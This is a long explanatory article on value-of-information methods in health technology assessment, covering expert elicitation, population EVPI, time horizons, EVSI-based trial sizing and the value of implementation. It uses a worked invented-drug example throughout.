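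The reference protocol for HTA by Bojke, Soares and colleagues recommends at least five experts, who should know the disease well and hold a range of views. Analysts should record any conflicts of interest. Experts do not need to know statistics beforehand, because the analysts train them. The training covers common biases such as overconfidence, and the difference between variation among patients and uncertainty about the average. An oncologist may know that some patients live for two months and others for ten years, but the analysts need to know how unsure the oncologist is about the average survival time.

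The questions should be about things experts can observe, such as how many of 100 patients will be alive after five years. Experts can answer with quantiles, which are values that divide up the probability, such as a median that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. Or they can make a histogram by distributing a fixed number of chips among ranges of possible values. An expert who put 12 of 20 chips on the invented drug's larger effect and the other eight on the smaller one would be giving the larger effect a 60% chance.

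After a trial run on a small group, analysts question each expert separately, show them what their answers imply, and let them revise. The analysts then fit a distribution to each expert's answers, combine the distributions, and record the experts' reasons so that outsiders can review them.

Researchers have tested few of these choices. Bojke, Soares and colleagues ran experiments with simulated data so that they knew the right answers. Quantiles and histograms worked about equally well. Participants who revised their estimates after seeing a summary of the group's answers were no more or less accurate than those who did not.

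### Three ways to combine expert opinions

The best-known protocols differ mainly in how they combine several opinions into one. In the Sheffield method, experts make private judgements, discuss them, and then agree on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

Roger Cooke's method scores the experts and gives those with better scores more weight in the final average. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* describes how experts answer calibration questions alongside the real ones. The researchers already know the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten such quantities, about nine should contain the true value. An expert whose ranges contain only four of the true values is overconfident. Experts also score better for narrower ranges, since anyone could capture the true values by giving very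 wide ones.

| | Sheffield method | Cooke's method | UK reference protocol (Bojke, Soares and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private judgements first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group discussion | Essential | Not required | Can follow |
| Final distribution | Agreed by the group | Average weighted by test scores | Average with equal weights |
| Main risk | Confident members sway the others | Test questions may not reflect skill at the real ones | Poor judges count as much as good ones |

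Supporters of Cooke's method point to its record in other fields. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise"* defends scoring by citing a comparison of score-based and equal weights across 62 elicitation studies. Bojke, Soares and colleagues doubt that analysts could produce meaningful scores in HTA. The answers to useful test questions, such as ten-year survival on a new drug, are usually unknown when NICE has to decide.

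The method used to combine experts' answers can change the estimated value of research about threefold. In *Using Expert Elicitation to Resolve Issues of Structural Uncertainty*, Bojke, Claxton and Bravo Vergel (2006) asked 15 experts how psoriatic arthritis progresses during treatment and after relapse, then combined the same answers in three ways. Sampling from all the experts' distributions, which amounts to taking an average, gave a value of information of £12.6 million. Treating the experts like studies in a meta-analysis gave £5.5 million if the method allowed for real differences between them, as a statistical test favoured, and £4 million if it did not.

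A simple average gives high values because it counts disagreement as uncertainty. If one expert put the chance of the invented drug's larger effect at 90% and another put it at 30%, their answers would imply EVPIs of £600 and £1,800. Averaging the two probabilities gives 60% and an EVPI of £2,400, higher than either expert's. Logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the experts' distributions together, is less cautious. Cooney and White (2023) explain in *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* that it rules out any value that even one expert considers implausible. In their example of two experts who disagree about a death rate, the 95% range is 0.40 to 2.79 with a simple average and 0.77 to 2.22 with logarithmic pooling.

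### How well experts have predicted survival

One expert elicitation can be checked against five years of results. It concerned tisagenlecleucel, a leukaemia treatment made from the patient's own immune cells. When the treatment's main trial had produced 18 months of survival data, Cope, Ayers and colleagues (2019) asked seven specialists to predict survival for children and young adults over the following years. *Integrating expert opinion with clinical trial data to extrapolate long-term survival* combined their answers with the trial data and forecast that 67.5% of patients would be alive after two years, 61.1% after three and 54.9% after five.

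In longer follow-up of the trial, 66% of patients were alive after two years and 63% after three. The drug's manufacturer, Novartis (2022), then reported five-year survival of 55%, almost exactly as forecast.

This evidence supports expert elicitation less strongly than it appears to. The trial data alone gave similar central forecasts, so the experts mainly narrowed the range around them. Even with their input, the 95% interval for five-year survival ran from 24.5% to 80.5%, wide enough to include most plausible results. Nearly all the experts came from the trial's own network, and one of the study's authors worked for Novartis.

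The individual answers also show a risk in weighting experts by their test scores. The most optimistic of the seven was almost exactly right about survival at two years, and was among the most confident. A test on that question would probably have given this expert a large weight. However, the same expert expected survival to barely fall after that, but it fell by 11 percentage points over the next three years. When Cooney and White reanalysed the data, the pooled opinions matched the results at two and three years better than the individual ones.

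Cooney and White also used simulations to test how accurate experts must be to improve a forecast. With the right type of survival curve, expert opinion generally helped if it was within 25% of the truth. For a true survival rate of 40%, that means between 30% and 50%. In a test with the wrong type of curve, opinion helped even when it was 40% too low. Expert judgement is therefore most useful where structural uncertainty is greatest, although nobody can know in advance whether a particular group of experts is accurate enough.

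### Whether expert estimates are too soft to use

Critics say that putting numbers on opinion makes guesses look like evidence. *It's Not the Model, It's the Way You Use It*, a commentary on modelling early in a treatment's development, quotes a warning by Grutters and colleagues about the "pseudo-certainty of the results". The threefold range in the arthritis study gives this worry some support, and so does the way companies have used elicitation. Forsyth, Uttley and colleagues (2025), in *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, found that only four of 35 recent NICE cancer appraisals had used a structured method to predict survival. Only one of the four mentioned training the experts, and none published their conflicts of interest. In one, the company checked its survival curves against the experts' most likely values and apparently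 ignored how unsure the experts were. NICE's first guidance on eliciting survival estimates came out in 2025, too late for these appraisals.

The main reply is that committees make the same judgements anyway, without stating them as probabilities. NICE's committee for tisagenlecleucel had to choose between models whose estimates of the share of patients cured varied by 35 percentage points. According to Latimer and Adler, it preferred a lower share than the manufacturer did, because the manufacturer's model predicted that more patients would be cured than were still free of relapse or other setbacks in the trials. This was a sensible judgement about which model was more likely to be right, but the committee did not have to say how much more likely. Reporting EVPI from one preferred model also involves a judgement about probabilities, because it gives every other model a probability of zero.

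The reply is a good argument for stating the probabilities, since others can then challenge them and update them when new data arrive. Stating them does not make them accurate, and a committee that treats an elicited 60% like a measured 60% may be worse off than one that knows it is guessing. Grutters and colleagues recommend showing non-specialists scenarios and threshold analyses, which calculate how far an input would have to move to change the decision. Suppose a study of the invented drug would cost the equivalent of £1,000 per patient. EVPI exceeds that if the chance of the larger effect is between about 17% and 83%. Experts who disagreed over whether the chance was 40% or 75% could still agree that the study was worth considering, while anyone who was 95% sure either way would have reason to rule it out.

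## Scaling the value to a population and a time horizon

The cost of a study does not depend on how many future patients benefit from its results, so analysts need a total value to compare with it. The NHS would use the same information each time it chose a treatment for another patient. Population EVPI is therefore EVPI per patient multiplied by the number of patients whose treatment the decision governs, with later patients discounted:

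**population EVPI = EVPI per patient × Σ Nₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ**

Nₜ is the number of patients who start treatment in year t, and r is the annual discount rate, which gives less weight to benefits that arrive later. Σ means adding up the terms for each year, from year 0 to the end of the decision horizon, the period over which analysts expect the choice to matter.

Suppose 5,000 patients a year become eligible for the invented drug. At £2,400 each, perfect information is worth £12 million for each year's patients. With a discount rate of 3.5%, the first year's £12 million counts in full, the second year's counts as £11.6 million, and each later year's counts for less.

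| Horizon | Patients | Patients after discounting | Population EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 25,000 | 23,400 | £56 million |
| 10 years | 50,000 | 43,000 | £103 million |
| 20 years | 100,000 | 73,500 | £177 million |

A £100 million research programme could not be worthwhile over five years, would cost just under the limit over ten, and might look like good value over 20. The discount rate makes less difference, especially over short horizons. Lowering it to 1.5% would raise the five-year total to only £58 million, but the 20-year total to £209 million.

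### Which patients to count

Some decisions affect only new cases, while others also affect people who already have the disease. *Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend the use of health technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2012) gives an example of each. In the first, patients take clopidogrel, which helps to prevent blood clots, for up to a year after an acute heart problem. Research that finishes after their treatment ends cannot change it, so only new cases count. The second is enhanced external counterpulsation, a treatment for angina. Angina is chronic, so people who already have it can benefit from new evidence if they are still alive when it arrives.

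If 20,000 existing patients could switch to the invented drug, they would add 20,000 × £2,400, or £48 million, raising the ten-year total to £151 million. This assumes that existing patients have as much to gain as new ones, which may not be true for people in the late stages of a disease.

Analysts also have to predict how many new cases there will be. If better prevention reduced new cases by 5% a year, the 20-year total would be £120 million instead of £177 million. If the research could change treatment only for a subgroup, only that subgroup should count.

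Most analyses count patients in one country, although a trial's results can be useful anywhere. *Value of Information Choices that Influence Estimates* (Koffijberg, Rothery and colleagues, 2018), a systematic review of 79 papers, points out that national totals probably understate the worldwide value of research. But analysts cannot simply multiply the English figure per patient by the number of patients worldwide. At a threshold of £15,000 per QALY, the invented drug's EVPI is zero, so a country with that threshold would add nothing to the total however many patients it had. A worldwide total also doesn't settle how much the NHS should spend, because each country would prefer another to pay for the trial.

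### What the horizon stands in for

Analysts stop counting patients at the end of the horizon, even though patients will still need treatment, because they expect something to have settled or replaced the decision by then. A better drug may arrive, other researchers may publish the answer, or the patent may expire and allow cheap generic copies.

Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008), in *The Half-Life of Truth*, argue that a fixed horizon is a proxy for these changes, and that modelling them directly would give better estimates. They treat the usual horizons as special cases. A finite horizon is like a sudden price change that ends the uncertainty about which treatment to choose, and an infinite horizon assumes that nothing ever changes. For the invented drug, an infinite horizon would give a total of £355 million.

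Suppose the drug's extra cost falls from £9,000 to £3,000 after year five. At that price the drug can never be worse than current care, so EVPI is zero from then on. The ten-year total falls from £103 million to the five-year figure of £56 million, and a 20-year horizon would give the same total.

Other events have different effects:

| What happens after year 5 | EVPI per patient from then on | Ten-year total |
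|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | £2,400 | £103 million |
| Extra cost falls to £6,000 | £1,200 | £80 million |
| Extra cost falls to £3,000 | £0 | £56 million |
| Rival arrives with a certain net benefit of £6,000 | £0 | £56 million |
| Rival arrives with a certain net benefit of £1,200 | £2,880 | £113 million |

The first rival is at least as good as the invented drug can be, so there is no longer any reason to study the invented drug. The second rival only matches the invented drug's expected net benefit. The NHS could now get £1,200 per patient for certain, and there is a 60% chance that perfect information would show that the invented drug is worth £4,800 more than that, so research on it is worth more after this rival arrives than before.

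Claxton and colleagues found the same two possibilities for clopidogrel. A rival that made it obsolete after five years had the same effect as a five-year horizon. A rival with a similar net benefit and similar uncertainty made research on clopidogrel more valuable, because the results would also help the NHS choose between the two drugs. Philips and colleagues conclude that the value of information about a whole decision may rise or fall over time, but the value of what current research can measure tends to decline, since a trial that starts today cannot test drugs that have not been invented yet.

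A price cut can also create a reason for research. If the invented drug's extra cost fell to £5,000, a health system with a threshold of £15,000 would want it only if its effect were large, and EVPI at that threshold would rise from zero to £1,400 per patient. If the price fell after year five, perfect information would be worth nothing over a five-year horizon and about £28 million over ten years.

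Research may change a drug's price, which affects who gains from the research. Claxton and colleagues note that when prices depend on research results, the NHS benefits from unfavourable results because it can pay less or restrict the drug's use, while the manufacturer can respond to favourable results by charging more. At £25,000 per QALY, where the NHS would reject the invented drug today, the chance of learning that the drug is good is worth £90 million over ten years. The NHS would get none of that value if the manufacturer then raised the price until the drug's net benefit was zero.

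### Predicting prices, rivals and product lifetimes

Modelling later events requires information that can be hard to find. When NICE appraised clopidogrel, its patent had seven years left. Claxton and colleagues assumed that generic versions would cost 25% of the original price once the patent expired, using an average from the Office of Fair Trading, then the UK's competition regulator. The lower price made clopidogrel more clearly worth using, which reduced the value of research for patients treated after year seven.

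The researchers had more trouble elsewhere. They found the American patent expiry dates for three psoriatic arthritis drugs, but not the British ones. They found signs of one possible new rival to clopidogrel but little about what it would be like, so they tried two extreme scenarios. They also searched trial registries for other studies that might soon answer the same questions. They found none, but could not tell whether none existed or the registries were incomplete. Philips and colleagues acknowledge that their approach raises significant technical challenges.

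One alternative is to base the horizon on how long drugs have lasted in the past. Hoyle's *Historical Lifetimes of Drugs in England* estimated a mean lifetime of 57 years and a median of 46 from 455 drugs launched between 1981 and 2007, excluding those with very low sales. Under certain assumptions, this made the population value of information 21 times the value for a single year. For the invented drug, that would be £252 million, the same as a fixed horizon of about 36 years would give at a 3.5% discount rate.

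These estimates are probably too long for most decisions about research. The sample includes no drugs launched before 1981, so a 57-year average depends on extending a fitted curve far beyond the data, as survival estimates in cancer appraisals do. A drug can also stay on sale long after the decision about it has become easy. If the invented drug became a cheap generic after five years, doctors might prescribe it for another 50, but nobody would need a trial to decide whether it was worth £3,000. Products in other fields may have much shorter lives, and developers can replace an AI model within months.

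A practical compromise is to model events with known dates, such as patent expiry, and use scenarios for the rest. Analysts can also assign probabilities to different horizons. If the decision about the invented drug were equally likely to matter for five years or 15, the expected total would be just under £100 million.

### What published analyses assume

Published analyses rarely do any of this. Koffijberg and colleagues found that analysts commonly use arbitrary horizons, such as five or ten years. Fenwick and colleagues describe analysts reporting the value for one year and then for ten to 20 years, also without a clear reason. For the invented drug, the five-year and 20-year totals differ by a factor of three, even though both use the same medical evidence.

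Analysts tend to be just as casual about the number of patients. *Are we over-estimating the value of further research?*, by Grimm, Dixon and Stevens, reviewed 29 published estimates of population value. In 27 of them, the analysts implicitly assumed that every eligible patient would receive the recommended treatment. One of the two exceptions, a study of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab, assumed that 67% would. The same uptake would reduce the invented drug's ten-year total from £103 million to £69 million. Only five of the 29 mentioned that the size of the population was uncertain, and none gave it a probability distribution. The search was small, but the pattern suggests that many published totals are too high.

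Some reports also give too little detail for readers to correct them. Mohiuddin, Fenwick and Payne (2015), in *Use of Value of Information in UK Health Technology Assessments*, examined 25 reports and found that they varied in how much detail they gave about methods. Koffijberg and colleagues warn funders against ranking research projects by their EVPI in pounds or dollars, because the totals may rest on very different assumptions. They suggest that analysts who cannot estimate a time horizon could at least report results for a common set of horizons, so that readers can compare studies.

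The *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards* (2023) for value-of-information studies, known as CHEERS-VOI, now cover these choices. They build on an existing reporting checklist for economic evaluations. According to the University of York, the new version keeps all 28 original items, modifies seven of them, including the study population, time horizon and discount rate, and adds six.

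### How to spot an inflated total

A reviewer can divide the total by the EVPI per patient. For the invented drug's 20-year figure, £177 million divided by £2,400 gives a discounted total of nearly 74,000 patients, equal to almost 15 years of new cases. The reviewer can then ask whether the price, the evidence and the competing treatments are likely to stay the same long enough to justify that number.

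The same arithmetic can show which discount rate the analysts used. In an example by Fenwick and colleagues, perfect information is worth two units of health per patient, for 100 patients a year over five years. The undiscounted total is 1,000 units, but they report 943, which matches a 3% rate with the first year undiscounted.

If the implied number of patients is larger than the number who could ever have the disease, the analysts may have counted people more than once. EVPI per patient usually covers the lifetime consequences of a treatment choice, so existing patients should be counted only once. Counting the 20,000 existing patients again every year for ten years would raise their contribution to the total from £48 million to £413 million.

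Fenwick and colleagues recommend that analysts justify their horizon and show how the results change with other horizons. If analysts don't do this, a reviewer can work out how long the decision would have to matter for the research to be worth its cost. For a £60 million programme on the invented drug, that would be at least six years, even if the programme gave perfect answers immediately. A real trial would need longer, because patients treated during the trial would not benefit from its results. If the drug's extra cost were due to fall to £3,000 after year five, the programme could never be worthwhile, although its cost is only about a third of the 20-year total.

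Other numbers can be more doubtful than the horizon. Raising the chance of the larger effect from 60% to 95% would cut the invented drug's ten-year total from about £103 million to about £13 million, a bigger change than shortening the horizon from 20 years to five.

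## Valuing a real trial and choosing its size

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from a particular study, allowing for the chance that its result is misleading. To get the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS), analysts multiply EVSI by the number of patients whom the result could help and subtract the study's cost. A study that would inform only this decision is not worth running if its ENBS is negative. Rothery and colleagues define the best study design as the one with the highest ENBS.

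The formula for EVSI is like the one for EVPPI, except that the decision-maker learns the study's data, X, instead of the true value of an input:

**EVSI = E[max E(NB | X)] − max E[NB]**

The calculation has five steps:

1. List the results that the study could produce, and work out how likely each one is on present beliefs.
2. For each result, use Bayes' rule to update those beliefs.
3. Choose the option with the highest expected net benefit under the updated beliefs.
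4. Average the net benefits of these choices, weighting each by the probability of the result that leads to it.
5. Subtract the expected net benefit of the best choice today.

### A trial of the invented drug

At £30,000 per QALY, the invented drug has a 60% chance of a £6,000 net benefit per patient and a 40% chance of a £6,000 loss. Suppose a trial has a 90% chance of a favourable result if the drug's effect is large, and a 20% chance if it is small.

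There is a 54% chance (0.6 × 0.9) that the effect is large and the trial is favourable, and an 8% chance (0.4 × 0.2) that the effect is small and the trial is favourable anyway. A favourable result therefore has a 62% chance of happening. If it does happen, the probability that the effect is large rises from 60% to 54/62, or 87%. The same steps give the figures for an unfavourable result:

| Trial result | Chance of this result | Chance of the larger effect afterwards | Expected net benefit of the drug | Choice |
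|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 62% | 87% | £4,452 | Adopt |
| Unfavourable | 38% | 16% | −£4,105 | Reject |

The trial has a 0.62 probability of a favourable result, after which the NHS would gain £4,452 per patient. It would gain nothing after an unfavourable result, so the expected value of deciding after the trial is 0.62 × £4,452, or £2,760 per patient. Adopting the drug today is worth £1,200 per patient, so the EVSI is the difference, £1,560 per patient.

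Perfect information would be worth £2,400. The trial is worth £840 less because it has an 8% chance of leading the NHS to adopt a poor drug, at an expected cost of £480, and a 6% chance of leading the NHS to reject a good one, at an expected cost of £360.

A trial can be too weak to have any value. If the probability of a favourable result were 0.6 under one effect and 0.4 under the other, an unfavourable result would leave the two effects equally likely and the drug's expected net benefit at zero, so the NHS could not gain by changing its choice, whatever the trial found.

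### Waiting for the results

If the results arrive after three years, about 14,500 of the ten-year total of 43,040 discounted patients will already have started treatment, leaving 28,540 who could benefit from the results. The trial is therefore worth 28,540 × £1,560, or £44.5 million. If it costs £10 million, its ENBS is £34.5 million. This calculation assumes that the NHS uses the drug in the meantime and that approval does not make the trial impossible to run.

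A larger trial would give a favourable result with probability 0.95 if the effect is large and 0.1 if it is small. This better evidence raises the EVSI to £1,980 per patient. But the trial takes four years, so only 24,030 discounted patients can benefit, for a total gain of £47.6 million. Subtracting the trial's £18 million cost leaves an ENBS of £29.6 million, which is lower than the smaller trial's, so the larger trial is the worse investment.

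The result depends on cost and delay together:

| Assumption | ENBS of smaller trial | ENBS of larger trial |
|---|---|---|
| As described | £34.5 million | £29.6 million |
| Larger trial also takes three years | £34.5 million | £38.5 million |
| Larger trial also costs £10 million | £34.5 million | £37.6 million |
| Decision matters for 20 years, not ten | £82.1 million | £90.0 million |
| Decision matters for five years | £3.8 million | −£9.4 million |
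| 500 patients a year, not 5,000 | −£5.5 million | −£13.2 million |

The larger trial would be the better choice if it were as quick or as cheap as the smaller one. It would also be better over a 20-year horizon, because more patients would be left to benefit from the better evidence. An analyst who chose the trial's size before working out its cost and duration could easily pick the wrong one.

Slow recruitment reduces a trial's value for the same reason. If the smaller trial reported a year late, it would lose about £7 million of its value, an amount equal to most of the cost of running it.

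### Sample sizes set by statistical power

Most trials get their size from a power calculation. Researchers choose the smallest difference between treatments that they want to detect, δ, and limit the chance of two errors. They usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and a 10% or 20% chance of missing a real difference of size δ. For a trial that compares two averages with 90% power, the formula is roughly:

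**patients per group = 21 × (σ / δ)²**

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome among patients. The formula has no term for the trial's cost, the number of future patients or the time they would wait. It gives the same trial size for a disease with 500 new patients a year as for one with 5,000, although in the running example the smaller trial is worth running only for the more common disease. Kunst, Wilson and colleagues (2019) object in *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* that researchers who rely on power alone could propose a large, expensive trial whose results have little value to society.

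A reviewer could also make the opposite mistake and turn down a worthwhile trial. If the invented drug has only a small effect, one trial would still give a favourable result 20% of the time and the other 10%, so a reviewer used to a 5% limit might reject both. Dymock, Marsh and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* that a trial conventionally dismissed as "underpowered" may still be worth its cost.

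The best size for a trial can depend on how much the health system will pay per QALY. *Pharmacist-led management of chronic pain in primary care*, a pilot trial, used EVSI to plan a full trial comparing pharmacist prescribing with usual care. The best size was 780 patients per group at £20,000 per QALY and 690 at £30,000. For a simpler service, in which pharmacists only reviewed patients' medicines, the best sizes were 540 and 460.

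The main weakness of sizing a trial this way is that EVSI, like EVPI, depends on prior beliefs. Someone already 95% sure of the invented drug's larger effect would value both trials at zero, because the drug would still be worth adopting even after an unfavourable result. A power calculation also needs assumptions, but it limits false positives regardless of prior beliefs, which matters when the people planning a trial hope the treatment works. Tuffaha (2020), in *Value of Information Analysis*, expects many researchers to find the new approach hard to accept, and suggests it can support power calculations without necessarily replacing them. One way to combine them is to use ENBS to compare designs that all meet a minimum standard for error.

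### Four ways to compute EVSI

The invented trial has only two possible results, but a real one has a vast number. The traditional method is nested simulation, as for EVPPI, except that each outer draw simulates the data a trial would collect instead of fixing an input. The computer then uses those data to update the beliefs before running the inner loop.

Kunst and colleagues describe four faster methods, which all start from the runs of the ordinary probabilistic analysis.

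**Regression** works as it does for EVPPI, except that a trial result replaces the input. For each run, the analyst simulates one trial result and summarises it as a trial report would, for example as an average difference between groups. In the running example, sorting the runs by whether the trial was favourable gives the £4,452 and −£4,105 in the table above.

**Importance sampling** also simulates a trial result for each run, but then weights all the runs by how likely that result would be if each run's inputs were true. After a favourable result, runs with the larger effect get a weight of 0.9 and runs with the smaller effect get 0.2. The weighted average is again £4,452.

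**Gaussian approximation** expresses existing evidence as a number of patients, called the effective sample size. For example, a belief about a success rate might be equivalent to having seen two successes and eight failures, which gives an effective sample size of ten (Li, Jalal and Heath, 2025, *A Nonparametric Approach for Estimating the Effective Sample Size in Gaussian Approximation*). If existing evidence is worth n₀ patients and the new trial has N, the trial is expected to remove a share N/(N + n₀) of the variance in the input. With n₀ = 100 and N = 300, that share is three-quarters. The analyst pulls the simulated inputs towards their average until their variance is that share of the original, and uses a regression to predict net benefit from the adjusted values.

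**Moment matching** uses full Bayesian updating, but for only 30 to 50 simulated trials. These show how much a trial would typically reduce the variance of net benefit. The analyst then rescales the expected net benefits already calculated for EVPPI so that their spread matches what such a trial would produce.

### How the methods compared

Heath, Kunst and colleagues (2019), a group that included developers of these methods, tested all four on three health models in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice*. They planned a chemotherapy trial with six outcomes, a survey of people with chronic pain in which only 68.7% returned the questionnaire, and a study of bowel cancer screening with up to 1,500 participants.

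| Method | Works well for | Main difficulty | Minutes taken (chemotherapy, pain, bowel cancer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Trials with few outcomes | Choosing a good summary of the data | 6, 12, 27 |
| Importance sampling | Trials with many outcomes | Large trials | 4, 86, 91 |
| Gaussian approximation | Comparing many trial sizes | Little existing evidence | 7, 22, 7 |
| Moment matching | Many outcomes and a fast model | Slow models, which it must rerun | 1, 2, 492 |
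| Nested simulation | Checking the other methods | Computing time | 60,480, 223,200, not attempted |

Nested simulation took the equivalent of 42 days of computing for the chemotherapy model and 155 days for the pain model. The four faster methods gave similar results to nested simulation for both models. They also broadly agreed with one another on the bowel cancer model, but Heath and colleagues had no independent result to check them against for that model.

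The tests also showed how each method can go wrong. Importance sampling gave a wrong answer for the bowel cancer study with 1,500 participants, because the probability of any exact set of results becomes tiny in a large study. In the pain survey, regression failed when the analyst summarised the answers by their ordinary average and variance, and worked only with a less obvious summary based on geometric means. The chemotherapy trial had six outcomes, which made it hard to find a regression that fitted well.

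Small errors in per-patient EVSI can matter once analysts multiply them by the population. If a method overstated the EVSI of the smaller trial of the invented drug by £100 per patient, the trial's ENBS would be almost £3 million too high.

### Twenty-four designs for one trial

*Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* (Breeze, Pidd and colleagues, 2025) used EVSI to plan a trial of SWiM, an online self-help programme for people who have just completed a weight-loss course. It aims to stop them regaining the weight and costs £221 per person. In a small feasibility study, participants weighed 3.9 kg less than the comparison group after six months, but the 95% interval ran from 7.8 kg less to 0.1 kg more.

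Four experts used the Sheffield method to estimate the effect at one and two years. At £20,000 per QALY, SWiM had a 75% chance of being worth its price across all patients, with an expected net benefit of £295 each.

The researchers compared trials of 500 and 2,000 people, with one or two years of follow-up, in six groups of patients. They used the regression method on 3,000 runs of a model that simulates individual patients. Half of the 24 designs had a positive ENBS. These are five of the designs:

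| People recruited from | Size and follow-up | EVSI per patient | Population EVSI | Trial cost | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural programmes | 500, two years | £17.06 | £2.69m | £2.00m | £0.69m |
| Behavioural programmes | 2,000, two years | £20.58 | £3.25m | £2.57m | £0.68m |
| Diabetes remission programme | 2,000, two years | £20.15 | £0.17m | £2.57m | −£2.40m |
| All programmes | 2,000, one year | £16.27 | £12.57m | £2.01m | £10.56m |
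| All programmes | 2,000, two years | £20.47 | £15.81m | £2.57m | £13.24m |

For behavioural programmes, quadrupling the size of the two-year trial raised EVSI but slightly lowered ENBS. The number of people completing the programmes made a much bigger difference to the trial's value. A large two-year trial was worth about £20 per patient both in the diabetes remission programme and across all programmes, but about 960 people a year complete the remission programme, compared with almost 90,000 for all programmes combined.

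These totals are probably too high, because they count all ten years of patients, including those treated before the results arrive. If results arrived a year after follow-up ended, the ENBS of the best design would fall from £13.2 million to about £7.9 million. Its advantage over a one-year trial of the same size would shrink from £2.7 million to about £0.2 million, and all four trials in behavioural programmes would cost more than they were worth. After this correction, there is still a case for a large trial across all programmes, but only a very weak one for a second year of follow-up.

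### When to stop collecting data

The same calculation can set the length of a trial that is already running. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* applies it to a trial of pembrolizumab plus axitinib for advanced kidney cancer. When NICE appraised the treatment, only 156 of the trial's 861 patients had died, so the combination's effect on survival was very uncertain.

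The manufacturer was paying for further follow-up, and the only extra cost counted for the NHS was £100,000 for a second appraisal. Longer follow-up still wasn't always better, because the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) rose as the survival estimates improved, then fell as fewer patients remained to benefit from them. It peaked at 18 more months, while the trial's plan implied about 31. The analysis assumed that the combination was priced so that it was just worth using, and that the NHS could fully reverse its approval a year after follow-up ended.

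Researchers can also recalculate ENBS while a trial is recruiting. In the design by Dymock and colleagues, they do so at each interim analysis and continue only if the next batch of patients is worth its cost. A rule based only on the next batch may stop a trial too soon. A single weak trial of the invented drug, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, was worth nothing, but two together would be worth £288 per patient, because two unfavourable results would change the choice.

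Checking results during a trial does not always save money. *The performance of a Bayesian value-based sequential clinical trial design* applied a related method to past data from the HERO trial and found little prospect of stopping early, mainly because the evidence on cost-effectiveness remained unclear. An earlier application to another trial, ProFHER, found the opposite.

### Delay, dropouts and trial patients

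Older EVSI calculations deducted the patients who took part in a trial but not those treated elsewhere while it ran. *Time and Expected Value of Sample Information Wait for No Patient* showed that analysts should deduct both groups and count the time needed for recruitment, follow-up and analysis. If the smaller trial of the invented drug had 1,000 participants, deducting only them would raise its estimated ENBS from £34.5 million to about £56 million. Ignoring delay altogether would also lead analysts to choose the wrong trial, because the larger one would appear to be worth £67 million and the smaller one £57 million.

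Another common error is to assume that every participant stays until the end. Breeze and colleagues assumed that 30% would drop out, so a trial of 2,000 people would provide complete data on 1,400. If dropouts changed the smaller trial's probabilities of a favourable result from 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.85 and 0.25, its EVSI would fall to £1,260 per patient and its ENBS to £26 million. Researchers can recruit extra people to make up the numbers, as planned in *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, but this adds to the cost and may take longer.

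Recruiting extra patients does not correct for dropout if the people who leave differ from those who stay. If patients drop out because a drug is not working, those who remain will make the drug look better than it is. Rothery and colleagues therefore advise analysts to build the expected dropouts, missing answers and measurement bias into the simulated data.

Analysts may also leave out the health that a trial's participants lose by receiving the worse treatment. Fenwick and colleagues count this loss as part of the cost of research. If the invented drug is the better choice on current evidence and half of the 1,000 participants receive the old treatment, those 500 lose an expected £1,200 each, or £600,000 in total. At £25,000 per QALY, the NHS would reject the drug, and the participants who receive it would instead lose an expected £500 each.

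These sums are small beside a £10 million budget, but they matter more when the disease is rare. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* adds up the expected gains of the trial's participants and of everyone treated afterwards, so each extra participant leaves one fewer patient to benefit from the result. If only 5,000 people would ever need the invented drug, a trial of 1,000 would enrol a fifth of them before anyone could act on the result.

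## Telling missing evidence apart from poor uptake

Patients can miss out on better care because nobody knows which treatment is better, or because doctors do not use the one that the evidence supports. Research can solve the first problem. The second usually needs other spending, such as on training or new clinics, and more trials may do little to fix it. Similarly, more safety research may do little to get AI developers to apply safeguards they already know about.

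The standard calculation of a trial's value assumes that every eligible patient gets whichever treatment NICE recommends. The NHS must normally fund a treatment that NICE recommends, but NICE cannot make doctors prescribe it. Doctors may have different incentives, disagree about what is good value, or not know what NICE knows. If uptake is poor, the standard calculation overstates the value of research and leaves out the value of improving uptake.

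### Four combinations of evidence and uptake

*The Value of Implementation and the Value of Information* (Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher, 2008) puts missing evidence and poor uptake into one framework. Information and implementation, meaning how far doctors use the best-value treatment, can each be either as they are now or perfect. The differences between the four resulting combinations show what each kind of improvement could be worth.

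Suppose that 40% of eligible patients get the invented drug if NICE recommends it, and nobody gets it if NICE does not. At £30,000 per QALY, the expected net benefit per eligible patient is:

| | Current information | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| **Current uptake (40%)** | £480 | £1,440 |
| **Full uptake** | £1,200 | £3,600 |

On current information, NICE recommends the drug, and 40% of patients get an expected benefit of £1,200 each, which averages £480 across all eligible patients. With perfect information, NICE would recommend the drug only if its effect were large. There is a 60% chance of that, and 40% of patients would then gain £6,000 each, so the average is 0.6 × 0.4 × £6,000, or £1,440.

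EVPI assumes full uptake, so it is the difference between the two figures in the bottom row, £2,400. If uptake stays at 40%, perfect information adds only £960, which Fenwick and colleagues call the "realizable" EVPI. The expected value of perfect implementation is the gain from raising uptake from 40% to 100%, which is £720 with current information.

Achieving both would add £3,120, while the two separate gains total only £1,680. The extra £1,440 is the value of better information to the 60% of patients who would not have received the recommended drug at current uptake. Over ten years, perfect information alone is worth £41 million, full uptake alone £31 million, and both together £134 million. If a research programme and an uptake programme cost £50 million each, a funder that considered them separately would reject both, even though together they could be worth £34 million more than they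 cost.

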